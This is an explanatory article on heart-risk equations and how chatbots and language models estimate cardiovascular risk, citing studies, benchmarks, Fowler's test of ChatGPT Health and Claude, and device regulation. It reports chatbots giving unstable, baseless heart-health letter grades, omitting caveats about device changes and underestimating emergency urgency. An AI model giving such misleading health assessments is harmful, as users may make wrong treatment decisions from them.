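Those estimates are relative risks, so they still needed a baseline. The group sorted European countries into four regions by their rate of cardiovascular deaths, from under 100 per 100,000 people to 300 or more. Using data on 10.8 million people, it estimated how many heart attacks and strokes occur for each cardiovascular death. It then adjusted the equation so that someone with average risk factors gets roughly the average risk for their region.

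A simplified version of such an equation is

risk = 1 − (1 − p₀)^HR

Here p₀ is the ten-year risk of a comparison person in the same region, and HR (the hazard ratio) is the patient's rate of events divided by that person's. Suppose HR is 2. If p₀ is 3%, the patient's risk is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%. If p₀ is 7%, it is 1 − 0.93², or 13.5%.

Real differences between regions are just as large. The working group's example is a 50-year-old man who smokes, with a blood pressure of 140, total cholesterol of 5.5 mmol/L and HDL cholesterol of 1.3. His risk is 5.9% in a low-risk country and 14.0% in a very-high-risk one. For a woman with the same measurements, the figures are 4.2% and 13.7%. A chatbot given every detail about either patient except the country can't determine which figure applies.

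SCORE2 is an imperfect standard because it ranks people by risk only moderately well. In 25 further studies with 1.1 million participants, its concordance index ranged from 67% to 81%.

### Two American equations for one patient

In March 2026, the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the American cholesterol guideline of 2018. Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* that doctors should now use a calculator called PREVENT instead of the older pooled cohort equations. Both estimate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The older equations are based on five American studies of Black and white participants, according to *Managing Hypercholesterolemia in Adults Older Than 75 years*, while PREVENT is based on data from more than 6 million people, according to *The Role of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Model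 Selection in Primary Prevention*.

*Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* applied both sets of equations to 50,123 primary care patients at Vanderbilt, a medical centre in Tennessee. The average estimated risk was 7.5% with the older equations and 3.6% with PREVENT. A patient whose two results matched these averages would see her estimated risk fall by about half, even though her age, blood pressure and cholesterol were the same in both calculations.

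Anyone deciding whether the imaginary patient should consider a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, has to compare her risk with the threshold for the equation that produced it. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) explains that about as many Americans have a risk of at least 3% with PREVENT as have a risk of at least 5% with the older equations, so doctors now start discussing statins at 3%. She qualifies for that discussion with either equation if its own threshold is used. A chatbot that compared her PREVENT risk of 3.6% with the old 5% threshold would tell her she doesn't. Among Vanderbilt patients not yet taking statins, switching to PREVENT without lowering the threshold cut the number eligible by 78%.

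The lower figure, from PREVENT, may be too low for a patient who is not taking a statin. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that the older equations overestimated risk in its whole population. But among people not taking statins, the older equations came close to the observed risk for most patients, and PREVENT's estimates were too low. This is probably because many people in recent populations take statins, which prevent some heart attacks. If so, PREVENT estimates how often people like the patient have heart attacks with the treatment they currently receive. Someone deciding whether to start a statin wants to know her risk without one, which is an interventional question.

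### Eleven models estimate the risk from memory

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, May 2026) reports how well eleven models do this without a calculator. A cardiologist wrote notes on 30 invented outpatients in Portuguese and translated them into English. Three other cardiologists agreed on the correct answers. SCORE2 applied to 20 of the patients. The other ten had a condition, such as diabetes or earlier heart disease, that determines the risk category without a calculation.

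Each model read every note once in each language. It had to list the risk factors, decide whether SCORE2 applied, estimate the ten-year risk and choose one of three categories: low-to-moderate, high or very high. The prompt included neither the equation nor the cut-offs between categories, so the models had to recall both.

All eleven found the risk factors almost perfectly. Their F1 scores, which fall when a model misses facts or reports wrong ones, were between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The categories were much less accurate. The researchers measured agreement with the experts using a weighted kappa:

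κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A two-category error counts four times as much as a one-category error. These are the results for six of the models.

| Model | Kappa | Correct category | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 0.68 | 58% | 34% | 4% |
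| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.61 | 63% | 10% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Grok-3 | 0.45 | 53% | 37% | 10% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.40 | 42% | 47% | 7% |

Eight doctors classified the same patients from the Portuguese notes. Their combined kappa was 0.52, but individual doctors ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. In the paper's table, eight of the eleven models did at least as well as the combined figure, though its text gives five. With only 30 patients, the confidence intervals are wide, from 0.44 to 0.84 for GPT-4o and from 0.28 to 0.67 for the doctors. The study therefore can't establish that even the best model beats a typical doctor. Six of the models were wrong by two categories at least once, and none of the doctors were.

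Ten of the eleven models underestimated the risk category more often than they overestimated it. The choice of patients may explain part of this. Twelve patients were already in the top category and only five were in the bottom one, so a model could underestimate 25 patients but overestimate only 18. But every model's SCORE2 percentages were also too low on average, by between 0.9 and 3.1 percentage points.

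MedJev and the clinicians in the earlier studies made the opposite error, often by a wide margin. A user therefore can't correct a chatbot's risk estimates by assuming they are always too high.

### Running the equation on the same facts

Ferreira Santos and colleagues then took the facts each model had extracted for the 20 patients who qualified for SCORE2, entered them into a spreadsheet containing the published equation, and read off the category.

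| Model | Kappa, model's own category | Kappa, equation with the model's extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Grok-3 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.87 |

All eleven models ended up between 0.85 and 0.90, and the weakest became almost as good as the best. The models had the right facts about the patients, so most of their errors came from the calculation or the choice of category.

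The models made errors at both steps. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 gave a percentage for every patient who qualified, but their risk category contradicted that percentage in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a percentage in only 18 of 40 answers. This probably explains most of the even lower consistency the paper reports for that model, whose category matched its percentage in 15 of the 40.

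The spreadsheet also had an advantage, because the researchers had already removed the patients for whom SCORE2 was the wrong tool. When the models had to screen patients themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly excluded 55% of the cases that qualified for SCORE2. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the more dangerous mistake of applying SCORE2 to 15% of the cases that did not qualify. Because the patients were invented, the risk estimates could not be checked against real heart attacks, and a kappa of 0.90 shows only agreement with experts who used SCORE2.

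### How a wrong category changes treatment

Doctors use the category to decide on drugs. *2025 Focused Update of the 2019 ESC/EAS Guidelines* (Mach, Koskinas and colleagues, 2025) bases the European advice on both the category and the level of LDL cholesterol, the type that builds up in artery walls. This is the advice for people with an LDL level between 2.6 and 3.0 mmol/L who have not had cardiovascular disease.

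| SCORE2 result | Category | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | Low | Lifestyle advice |
| 2% to under 10% | Moderate | Lifestyle changes, and perhaps a drug if these are not enough |
| 10% to under 20% | High | Lifestyle changes and a drug |
| 20% or more | Very high | Lifestyle changes and a drug |

The eleven-model study used the 2021 cut-offs, which vary with age. Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimates were 3.1 percentage points too low on average. An error of that size would lower a 12% risk to about 9%, and a patient who should start a drug now would hear that lifestyle changes might be enough.

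A low estimate also makes treatment look less useful. Mach and colleagues assume that lowering LDL cholesterol by 1 mmol/L cuts a person's risk by about a fifth. For the 50-year-old smoker in a very-high-risk country, risk would fall by 2.8 percentage points, from 14.0% to 11.2%. If a chatbot used the figure for a low-risk country, the estimated reduction would be only 1.2 points.

Some wrong categories are minor errors. Mach and colleagues describe the cut-offs as partly arbitrary, because risk rises continuously. Moving from 10.1% to 9.9% changes the category but hardly changes the patient's situation. Kappa still counts that as a full error of one category.

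### Scores from real hospital documents

The spreadsheet experiment suggests having the model read the notes and ordinary software do the calculation. In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested this on the records of 255 patients at a German heart centre, 179 with atrial fibrillation (a type of irregular heartbeat) and 76 with a severely narrowed heart valve.

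They calculated three scores. CHA₂DS₂-VASc estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, HAS-BLED the risk of serious bleeding, and EuroSCORE II the risk of dying after heart surgery. Cardiologists reviewed the records to establish the correct scores. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then worked in three ways:

- Alone, the model read the documents and calculated the score itself.
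- With retrieval, the model also received passages from papers and guidelines about the score, and software did the final calculation.
- In the pipeline, the model followed cardiologists' written instructions for finding each component, and software did the final calculation.

The table also includes the scores that the patients' own doctors had recorded. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement in much the same way as kappa, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The typical error combines scores in points with scores in percentages, so it is useful only for comparing the rows.

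| Method | Agreement (alpha) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded scores | 0.31 | 1.34 |
| Model alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Model with retrieval | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Pipeline | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The models working alone had trouble with definitions. HAS-BLED gives a point for high blood pressure only if the systolic reading is above 160. The models often gave the point to anyone with a diagnosis of high blood pressure, even if drugs were controlling it.

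They also had trouble with the arithmetic, but only when it was complicated. CHA₂DS₂-VASc is a sum of points, and more than 97% of each model's totals matched the components it had listed. EuroSCORE II uses a logistic equation:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics. If s is −3.5, the risk is 2.9%, and if s is −3, it is 4.7%. A small mistake in the sum can therefore move a patient across the 4% cut-off that separates the two lowest risk groups. For five of the six models, at most 15.8% of the EuroSCORE II results matched the model's own listed components. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, though it too gave some results that its components could not reproduce.

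The retrieval results show that software for the final step is not enough. Both the retrieval method and the pipeline used it, so the gap between 0.39 and 0.78 must come mainly from how the models found the components. Papers about a score seldom explain how to recognise each component in a messy hospital letter, but the cardiologists' instructions did. For example, the model was to count a patient as diabetic if the latest HbA1c result was high enough, even if no letter mentioned diabetes.

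The better scores could have changed treatment. Doctors had recorded a CHA₂DS₂-VASc score for 142 of the patients with atrial fibrillation. Using DeepSeek-R1, the pipeline correctly identified 11 of them whose doctors should have recommended a blood thinner but had not. Both the pipeline and the doctors missed two others.

The comparison with doctors uses their routine paperwork, not the best they can do. Some may have copied an old score from an earlier visit, and only 20.1% of the patients with atrial fibrillation had a HAS-BLED score on record. *Large Language Models in Cardiovascular Prevention* (Ferreira Santos and Dores, 2026) cites surveys in which fewer than half of physicians regularly used a heart risk calculator. The pipeline's instructions may also fit this hospital's letter style better than another's.

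### Different scores for the same patient

Unlike a calculator, a language model may give different answers when given the same data. The University of Washington's *AI inconsistently assesses cardiac risk from chest pain* describes a 2024 study by Thomas Heston and Lawrence Lewis. They gave ChatGPT-4 data on invented patients with chest pain and asked it to score each dataset five times. They compared its answers with TIMI and HEART, two scores that emergency doctors use to judge the danger of a heart attack or similar event.

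ChatGPT-4's score differed from the correct one 45% to 48% of the time. For a patient with a TIMI score of 2, it might answer 0, 1, 2 or 3. In a third dataset, with 44 characteristics and no laboratory results, at least three of its five answers agreed for only 56% of patients.

The high accuracy on CHA₂DS₂-VASc totals suggests that newer models have largely overcome this problem for simple sums. Even if the model adds correctly, the score is wrong if it gives points for the wrong things, as it did for blood pressure in HAS-BLED.

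### A chatbot connected to QRISK3

In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) connected GPT-4 to QRISK3, the heart risk calculator that British guidelines recommend, as well as to the paper describing it and the guidelines themselves. When someone asks about a patient's risk in ordinary conversation, the model selects a tool, passes it the patient's details and reports the result.

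The researchers asked 127 questions about QRISK3 and how to use it. The connected system answered 126 correctly, compared with 56 for GPT-4 alone. On the ten questions that asked for a particular patient's risk, the connected system was right every time and GPT-4 alone was never right. GPT-4 alone also never listed all 21 of the calculator's inputs, and in nine of ten answers it added some that QRISK3 does not use, such as asthma.

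GPT-4, whose training data ended in April 2023, also kept giving an outdated age range of 40 to 84. Until May 2023, the guidelines recommended regular risk reviews for people over 40. They now recommend QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84. The connected system used the same model but looked up the current guideline and gave the right range. A model trained on the old American thresholds could make the same kind of mistake with PREVENT.

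As in the German study, the type of score made a difference. Imrie and colleagues also tested a version of the model connected to CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a simple points system, and it answered 104 of 106 questions correctly. The model alone answered 79 correctly, mainly because it had learned the points system.

Users can check whether an answer came from QRISK3 and which inputs the model passed on. But the test was fairly easy. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, usually asked each one only once, and did not include badly worded ones.

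The connected system correctly answered all ten questions about how a patient's risk would change if one characteristic changed, by running QRISK3 again with the new value. These answers still need caution, because QRISK3's estimates are observational and may not predict the effect of an intervention. If the patient's blood pressure is 160, entering 130 gives the risk of similar people whose blood pressure is 130. Someone who lowers their blood pressure to 130 with a drug may not reach that risk, because years of high pressure may already have damaged their arteries.

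### The wrong equation or a missing input

A model connected to a calculator still has to select the right one. SCORE2 isn't meant for people with diabetes or people over 69, and each group has its own version. Mach and colleagues also warn against using it for anyone who already takes a cholesterol-lowering drug. The equation would treat that person's lowered cholesterol as if it had always been low. Someone at home might easily type in their latest cholesterol result without mentioning that they take a statin, or ask about their risk without naming their country.

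They may also not know all the inputs. Two of the notes in the eleven-model study didn't say whether the patient smoked. GPT-5 refused to choose a category for these patients in either language, and the study's accuracy figure counted all four refusals as errors. Refusing was reasonable, because SCORE2 can't run without that input. But a chatbot could do better by giving both answers, or an average weighted by how many similar people smoke. If 20% do, and the risk is 6% for smokers and 3% for non-smokers, the average is 3.6%. Calculating that average requires another population frequency. Assuming that a missing value is normal is simpler, but it tends to underestimate the risk. Even the cardiologists who set the correct scores in the German study assumed that missing laboratory results were normal.

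Many questions have no standard equation. Roeschl and colleagues mention two systems, AgentMD and RiskAgent, that give models a wider range of medical tools, but a model can only use a calculator that someone has built. Otherwise it needs data, and web search alone did not raise GPT-4.1's scores on survey questions. A better method would split the work the same way, with the model writing a query and software counting the matching people in survey records. This is harder than running SCORE2, whose working group had already chosen the outcome, inputs and population. For the woman who suspects diabetes, the model would have to make those choices itself, and one bad choice could make the figure several times too high even if the software counts correctly.

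### Turning a correct number into words

A chatbot may get the right figure from a calculator and then describe it as "unlikely" or "fairly high". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) tested how well nine models choose such words. Each model was given 100 simulated estimates of one probability, such as a patient's chance of having cancer. It then had to pick one of seven phrases for the probability, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and describe how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

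The researchers call their main measure a calibration score, but it mostly measures whether a model uses stronger phrases for higher probabilities. A model scores 1 if it always does so and uses the whole range of phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96. Two versions of Qwen3 came next with 0.78 and 0.70, and a small DeepSeek model scored 0.18.

Judged by the probabilities that experts attach to each phrase, GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 percentage points on average, and those of seven other models by 24 to 41 points. All the models tended to overstate the probability. A model that overstated a 15% risk by 35 points would describe it as "about as likely as not".

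Most of the nine were small models, so the poor results are weak evidence about the largest ones. But even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 when it described how certain a prediction was. Like the others, it used a few moderate phrases whether the estimates were tightly grouped or widely spread. Its score rose to 0.57 with a different measure of spread. Giving the models the exact probability and a figure for its certainty did not improve their choice of phrases, so the difficulty seems to be with the wording rather than the arithmetic.

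For heart disease, even perfect use of these phrases would lose important information. The lowest probability in the test was 5% and the next was 15%, but American doctors start discussing statins at 3%, recommend them at 5% and recommend a stronger dose at 10%. Someone could reasonably call risks of 2% and 8% both "very unlikely", although the guideline recommends a statin at 8% and usually not at 2%. A chatbot that has run the equation should therefore report the number, along with the equation and the population it comes from.

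## Letter grades for heart health from ChatGPT and Claude

In January 2026, two chatbots each graded one man's heart health with a single letter, without giving a probability, an equation or a population. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, used ChatGPT Health, a new part of ChatGPT that could read users' health apps and medical records. He gave it ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. When he asked for "simple scores for heart health and longevity", it gave him an F.

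His column also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. When he questioned the F, ChatGPT called it a rough reading of device data and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. He connected them and later repeated the question several times. He also tried Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which had just gained access to the same kind of data.

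| Chatbot | Situation | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Watch data only | F |
| ChatGPT Health | Medical records added | D |
| ChatGPT Health | Question repeated | F to B |
| Claude | First answer | C |
| Claude | Question repeated | C to B− |

Fowler's doctor rejected the F. He said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Cardiologist Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Institute, an expert on AI in medicine, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless".

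Both companies replied that their products were in early testing and were not meant to provide clinical assessments. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the swings in Fowler's grades. It suggested that ChatGPT might weigh the connected data sources slightly differently between conversations, and said it was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbots' outputs naturally vary.

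### What an F would have to mean

A school grade has a clear meaning because the teacher knows what the test covered and how well other pupils did. A grade for heart health likewise needs a defined outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years, and a group for comparison, but the grades Fowler reports came with neither.

The choice of group can change the grade completely. Suppose a man of 50 has a 3% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. This figure and those for the other groups are invented.

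| Comparison group | Their average risk | His risk relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Men of his age | 5% | 0.6 |
| Men of his age who run regularly | 2% | 1.5 |
| Men of 30 | 0.3% | 10 |

He might deserve a B in the first group, a D in the second and an F in the third, though his own risk is 3% in all three. "Longevity" is a further problem because it concerns death from any cause, including cancer and accidents.

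The American Heart Association's Life's Essential 8 averages eight scores, for diet, physical activity, smoking, sleep, body mass index, blood lipids, blood glucose and blood pressure. The average runs from 0 to 100, and a score below 50 is low. *Association of the American Heart Association's new "Life's Essential 8" with all-cause and cardiovascular disease-specific mortality* applied it to 19,951 American adults aged 30 to 79 in NHANES and followed them for a median of 7.6 years. About 24% had a low score and 19.5% had a high score (75 or more). After adjustment for other differences, people with high scores died at 0.42 times the rate of people with low scores.

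A "low" score on this scale puts someone in roughly the bottom quarter of American adults, a group with about 2.4 times the death rate of the top fifth. The score doesn't give a probability, but anyone can look up what it means.

### Fitness and heart-rate estimates from a watch

ChatGPT had Fowler's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it based much of its low grade on VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. Measuring this properly requires a treadmill and a mask. The watch estimates it from the heart's response to ordinary walks and runs, and Fowler notes that independent researchers found these estimates to be 13% too low on average.

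That figure probably comes from Lambe, O'Grady and colleagues (2025), who tested 28 people in *Investigating the accuracy of Apple Watch VO2 max measurements*. Their 13% is the average size of the errors, whether too high or too low. On average, the watch underestimated VO2 max by 6.07 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute, or about 12% of the participants' true average.

The average also hides large differences between people. *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer watch with treadmill tests in 35 healthy adults. The watch put 14% of them in the right fitness band, based on American reference data, and 51% at least two bands away. Most participants were in their twenties and very fit, so the results may not apply to Fowler. An earlier study found that the Apple Watch tended to overestimate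 VO2 max in unfit people.

An error that moves someone several fitness bands may matter much less for their risk. Lambe and colleagues cite research in which each additional 3.5 units of VO2 max went with an 11% lower risk of death. In their study, the watch was 6.25 units too low on average, which would make the risk of death look

(1 / 0.89)^(6.25 / 3.5) ≈ 1.23

times as high as it is. A man with a 3% risk would appear to have 3.7%. Yet the researchers note that the same error could move him two or three bands down the fitness scale. A chatbot that graded fitness bands instead of risk would therefore turn a modest error into a much worse grade.

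ChatGPT also emphasised heart-rate variability, which measures how much the time between heartbeats varies. Topol warned against using it as the main basis for a judgement. *The Validity of Apple Watch Series 9 and Ultra 2* found that the watches underestimated heart-rate variability by 8.31 milliseconds on average. *Biostrap Kairos Wristband Versus Electrocardiography for Resting Heart Rate Variability Assessment* reports that, for most people, readings from the same two watch models ranged from about 54 milliseconds too low to 37 too high.

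Resting heart rate was much more accurate in the first of these studies, with an average difference of 0.1 beats per minute. But Fowler's data came from a series of watches over ten years, and when ChatGPT charted his resting heart rate at his request, the chart showed a jump whenever he had bought a new watch. ChatGPT had earlier told him to see a doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate, but did not mention that some of the increase may have come from the change of device.

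### Several grades for the same person

Fowler found that some of ChatGPT's answers left out his age, gender or recent vital signs, and that others left out blood tests it could access. This could explain part of the instability. Leaving out his age changes the group he is compared with, and leaving out the blood tests makes the answer rely more on the watch data. OpenAI's suggestion about how ChatGPT weighs data sources fits this explanation, although a swing from F to B is not a slight difference.

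Randomness in how a chatbot picks its words can also change the grade. Asking many times and averaging the answers would reduce this variation. If F, D, C and B were equally likely and counted as 0, 1, 2 and 3, one answer would typically miss the average of 1.5 by about a whole grade, while the average of nine answers would miss it by about 0.4. But the 1.5 would itself be wrong if every answer relied too heavily on VO2 max. Claude's grades varied less, but in Fowler's view it was also too uncritical of the VO2 max data, and it gave that component a D+.

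Instability is useful to a patient in one way, because someone who gets an F and then a B from the same data knows that at least one grade is wrong. A patient who gets only the F has no such warning.

### An answer Fowler could have used

A better reply would have started with the outcome and the time period. ChatGPT could have collected any missing details from him, then entered his age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and other details into an equation such as PREVENT. For the imaginary 50-year-old man, the reply might have read: "About 3 in 100 American men with your measurements have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The average for men your age is 5 in 100." It should also have named the equation and its inputs.

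The watch data belong in a separate part of the answer. They can show whether Fowler walks more than he did five years ago. He found ChatGPT useful for narrow questions like this, such as how his activity changed after he had children. That part could also include VO2 max, with its likely error and a warning about changes of device. Adding VO2 max to the risk estimate would require data on how watch readings relate to later heart attacks among people with the same blood pressure and cholesterol. Topol similarly says that a useful system has to allow for noise in body data and link the data to people's eventual health.

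A refusal would also have been defensible. Fowler asks why the chatbots did not simply say that they couldn't grade his heart health.

Both chatbots refused to estimate the age at which Fowler would die. He reports no explanation from either company. Developers may train chatbots to avoid explicit predictions of death, while a request for a grade looks more like a request for feedback. Naming an age could also cause distress and suggest far more precision than anyone has. But an F for longevity is upsetting too (Fowler writes that he "freaked out and went for a run"), and it implies an early death without giving an age.

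The refused question was in some ways easier to answer responsibly. National life tables show how many more years men of each age live on average, and how widely their ages at death vary. A chatbot could have quoted those figures, named the population and explained that they do not predict one man's death. No comparable table exists for an undefined grade. A consistent rule would be to answer either question only when data from a stated population support the answer.

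### A kinder reading

Fowler's test covers only one man, and nobody else can check it without his records. The product was also unfinished. In *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), Goldman reports that it opened with a waiting list and a small group of early users. Companies normally use limited releases to find such faults. The test shows that a user could get very different grades, but not how often other users did.

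MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* compares Fowler's experience with that of Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare. Gleason's daughter Morgan has a rare autoimmune disease, and a clinical trial had rejected her because she also had ulcerative colitis. Morgan uploaded her records to ChatGPT Health and asked for another trial. It suggested the same one, on the grounds that her records pointed to a different form of colitis that would not exclude her. It also found an old tonsil biopsy report, which her doctors had missed, that recommended checking for autoimmune disease.

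The physician Robert Wachter, who spoke at the same event, cited Fowler's story as a warning. He considers the current tools useful but expects the best ones for patients to be more specific to the individual than a general chatbot. Gleason replied that the models would keep improving and that patients should use them with a doctor.

These accounts are compatible because the tasks were different. ChatGPT helped Morgan by finding statements in a long record, and a doctor could confirm the biopsy report by reading it. The suggestion about her colitis needed a specialist's judgement, but it also pointed to evidence in the file. Goldman tells a similar story from Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive who used ChatGPT to check a prescribed antibiotic against her medical history. ChatGPT warned that the drug could reactivate an earlier infection. Answering Fowler's question required data on what happens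 to other people with similar measurements, which no personal record contains.

### The release in July and later tests

On 23 July 2026, OpenAI opened the feature to adult users across the United States, including those on the free plan. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes several changes. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation, because more than 70% of early users' health conversations happened outside the special section. Users can correct their lists of conditions and medicines and add their family history. Newer models answer health questions, and physicians tested the product with connected data before its release.

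Corrected records could remove one source of bad estimates. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after someone stops taking it, and a risk equation that includes treatment would then have a false input. But the announcement gives no figures on whether repeated questions now get the same answer, the improvement OpenAI had promised Fowler.

Researchers had already systematically tested how well ChatGPT Health judges urgency, rather than risk. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 patient descriptions and presented each in 16 versions. ChatGPT had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department. In cases with one correct answer, it recommended too little urgency in 52% of responses to emergencies and too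 much in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases.

The 52% comes from only two medical situations. ChatGPT underestimated the urgency of a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and of a dangerous complication of diabetes in 5 of 32. In a further test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, it made no such errors in 128 responses. At the July launch, OpenAI's Ashley Alexander said that the company's latest models recommended emergency care correctly more than 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The 52% and 99% figures come from different models and cases, so they do not contradict each other.

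Adding test results and vital signs raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly by preventing unnecessary doctor's visits, but showed no clear benefit in emergencies. The share of emergency responses with too little urgency was 56% with these data and 47% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More personal data also did not produce a sound answer for Fowler, who received a D after connecting his records.

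The closest test of a chatbot's ability to read watch data is *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which came out in September. It has 4,084 multiple-choice questions about 200 real people with up to 500 days of measurements each. Every question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 72.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 60.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 51.2%.

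GPT-5.4 did much better when it could run Python code on the measurements, scoring 71.3%. Most of the gain came on questions that required calculation, where its score rose from 45.0% to 72.9%. On questions about what the data meant for health, its score rose only from 63.5% to 68.1%. Software can therefore correct many of the arithmetic errors here, as it did for heart risk equations.

Without code, GPT-5.4 also seemed to rely on familiar associations. When judging how strongly two measurements were linked in one person's data, it was right 63% of the time for pairs with an obvious link, such as steps and calories burned, but only 15% of the time for equally strong links that it could discover only from the data, such as resting heart rate and stress. A chatbot with this weakness could convincingly describe a typical watch owner but miss what is unusual about the user.

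Lee, Chen and colleagues gave the models figures from a larger group of watch users for five measurements, including resting heart rate and heart-rate variability, so that the models could compare each person with others. Fowler's grades lacked such figures. But the correct answers came from calculations on the data and from published findings, not from what later happened to the 200 people, so a perfect score would not show that a model can predict a heart attack.

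Other benchmarks are further from everyday use. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) reviewed 53,587 tasks from eight benchmarks on personal health data. Most tasks concerned analysis, and few concerned earlier steps such as deciding what to measure and collecting the data. Those steps caused some of Fowler's trouble, because his devices changed and one of the main measurements was an estimate. Researchers can reuse only four of the eight benchmarks to test a new system, which makes it hard to tell whether an updated chatbot has improved.

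### Disease risks and medical device law

In the United States and the European Union, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. American law covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied this law to personal risk estimates before. In 2013, it told the genetic testing company 23andMe to stop marketing health reports that the agency had not authorised, and in 2017 it allowed the company to report genetic risks for ten conditions.

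The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software, but only if it advises health professionals and lets them review the basis for its recommendations. A chatbot that gives a risk directly to a patient doesn't meet that condition. FDA guidance from 2022 placed risk scores for a specific disease outside the exemption, even in software for professionals. A January 2026 revision was more lenient towards software for professionals, but guidance cannot extend the law's exemption to software for patients. The FDA can, however, choose not to enforce the rules for products it considers low-risk.

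Another exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The FDA's guidance on wellness products, also revised in January 2026, lets companies mention well-established links between healthy habits and disease. "Walking more may help reduce your risk of heart disease" would probably qualify. "Your ten-year risk of a heart attack is 8%" fits the exemption poorly, because it estimates one person's risk of a disease.

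Fowler quotes Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, as saying that the agency should "get out of the way as a regulator" to promote AI. Makary still opposed products making medical claims without FDA review. OpenAI and Anthropic say their chatbots only provide information. This disclaimer does not settle the legal question, because the FDA can also consider a product's advertising and the circumstances of its sale.

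European law is more explicit about risk, because the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 lists the "prediction" and "prognosis" of disease among the purposes that make software a device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It moves to a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The regulation excludes general-purpose software and software for lifestyle and well-being, so here too the maker's stated purpose matters a great deal. OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from early access to ChatGPT Health, according to its help page *What is ChatGPT Health?* Device law and data protection law are both possible reasons.

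Rules based on purpose can give chatbot developers who want to avoid regulation a reason to prefer vague grades. An F for "heart health" doesn't refer to a disease or predict an event, so a company can more easily present it as wellness information. It is more useful to say that 3 in 100 similar men have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, but that is plainly a prediction of disease.

Regulators could reduce that incentive by testing what a product tells people when they ask how they are doing, whatever the company calls the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. A Florida man is asking a court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe, according to Fierce Healthcare. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lungs.

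## "Normal" liver test ranges in Google's search summaries

The normal range for a blood test describes a population, just as a risk figure does, and it can be right for one group and wrong for another. A person who searches for the range, however, expects a fixed fact such as "7 to 55". In January 2026, Google withdrew its AI-written answers to two searches about liver tests after The Guardian, a British newspaper, reported that they gave ranges without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality.

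### The middle 95% of healthy people

Laboratories call a normal range a reference interval. Timbrell (2024), in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, describes the usual way of setting one. A laboratory tests people who appear free of disease and, by convention, uses the middle 95% of their results as the range. This leaves 5% of healthy people outside the range, half above and half below.

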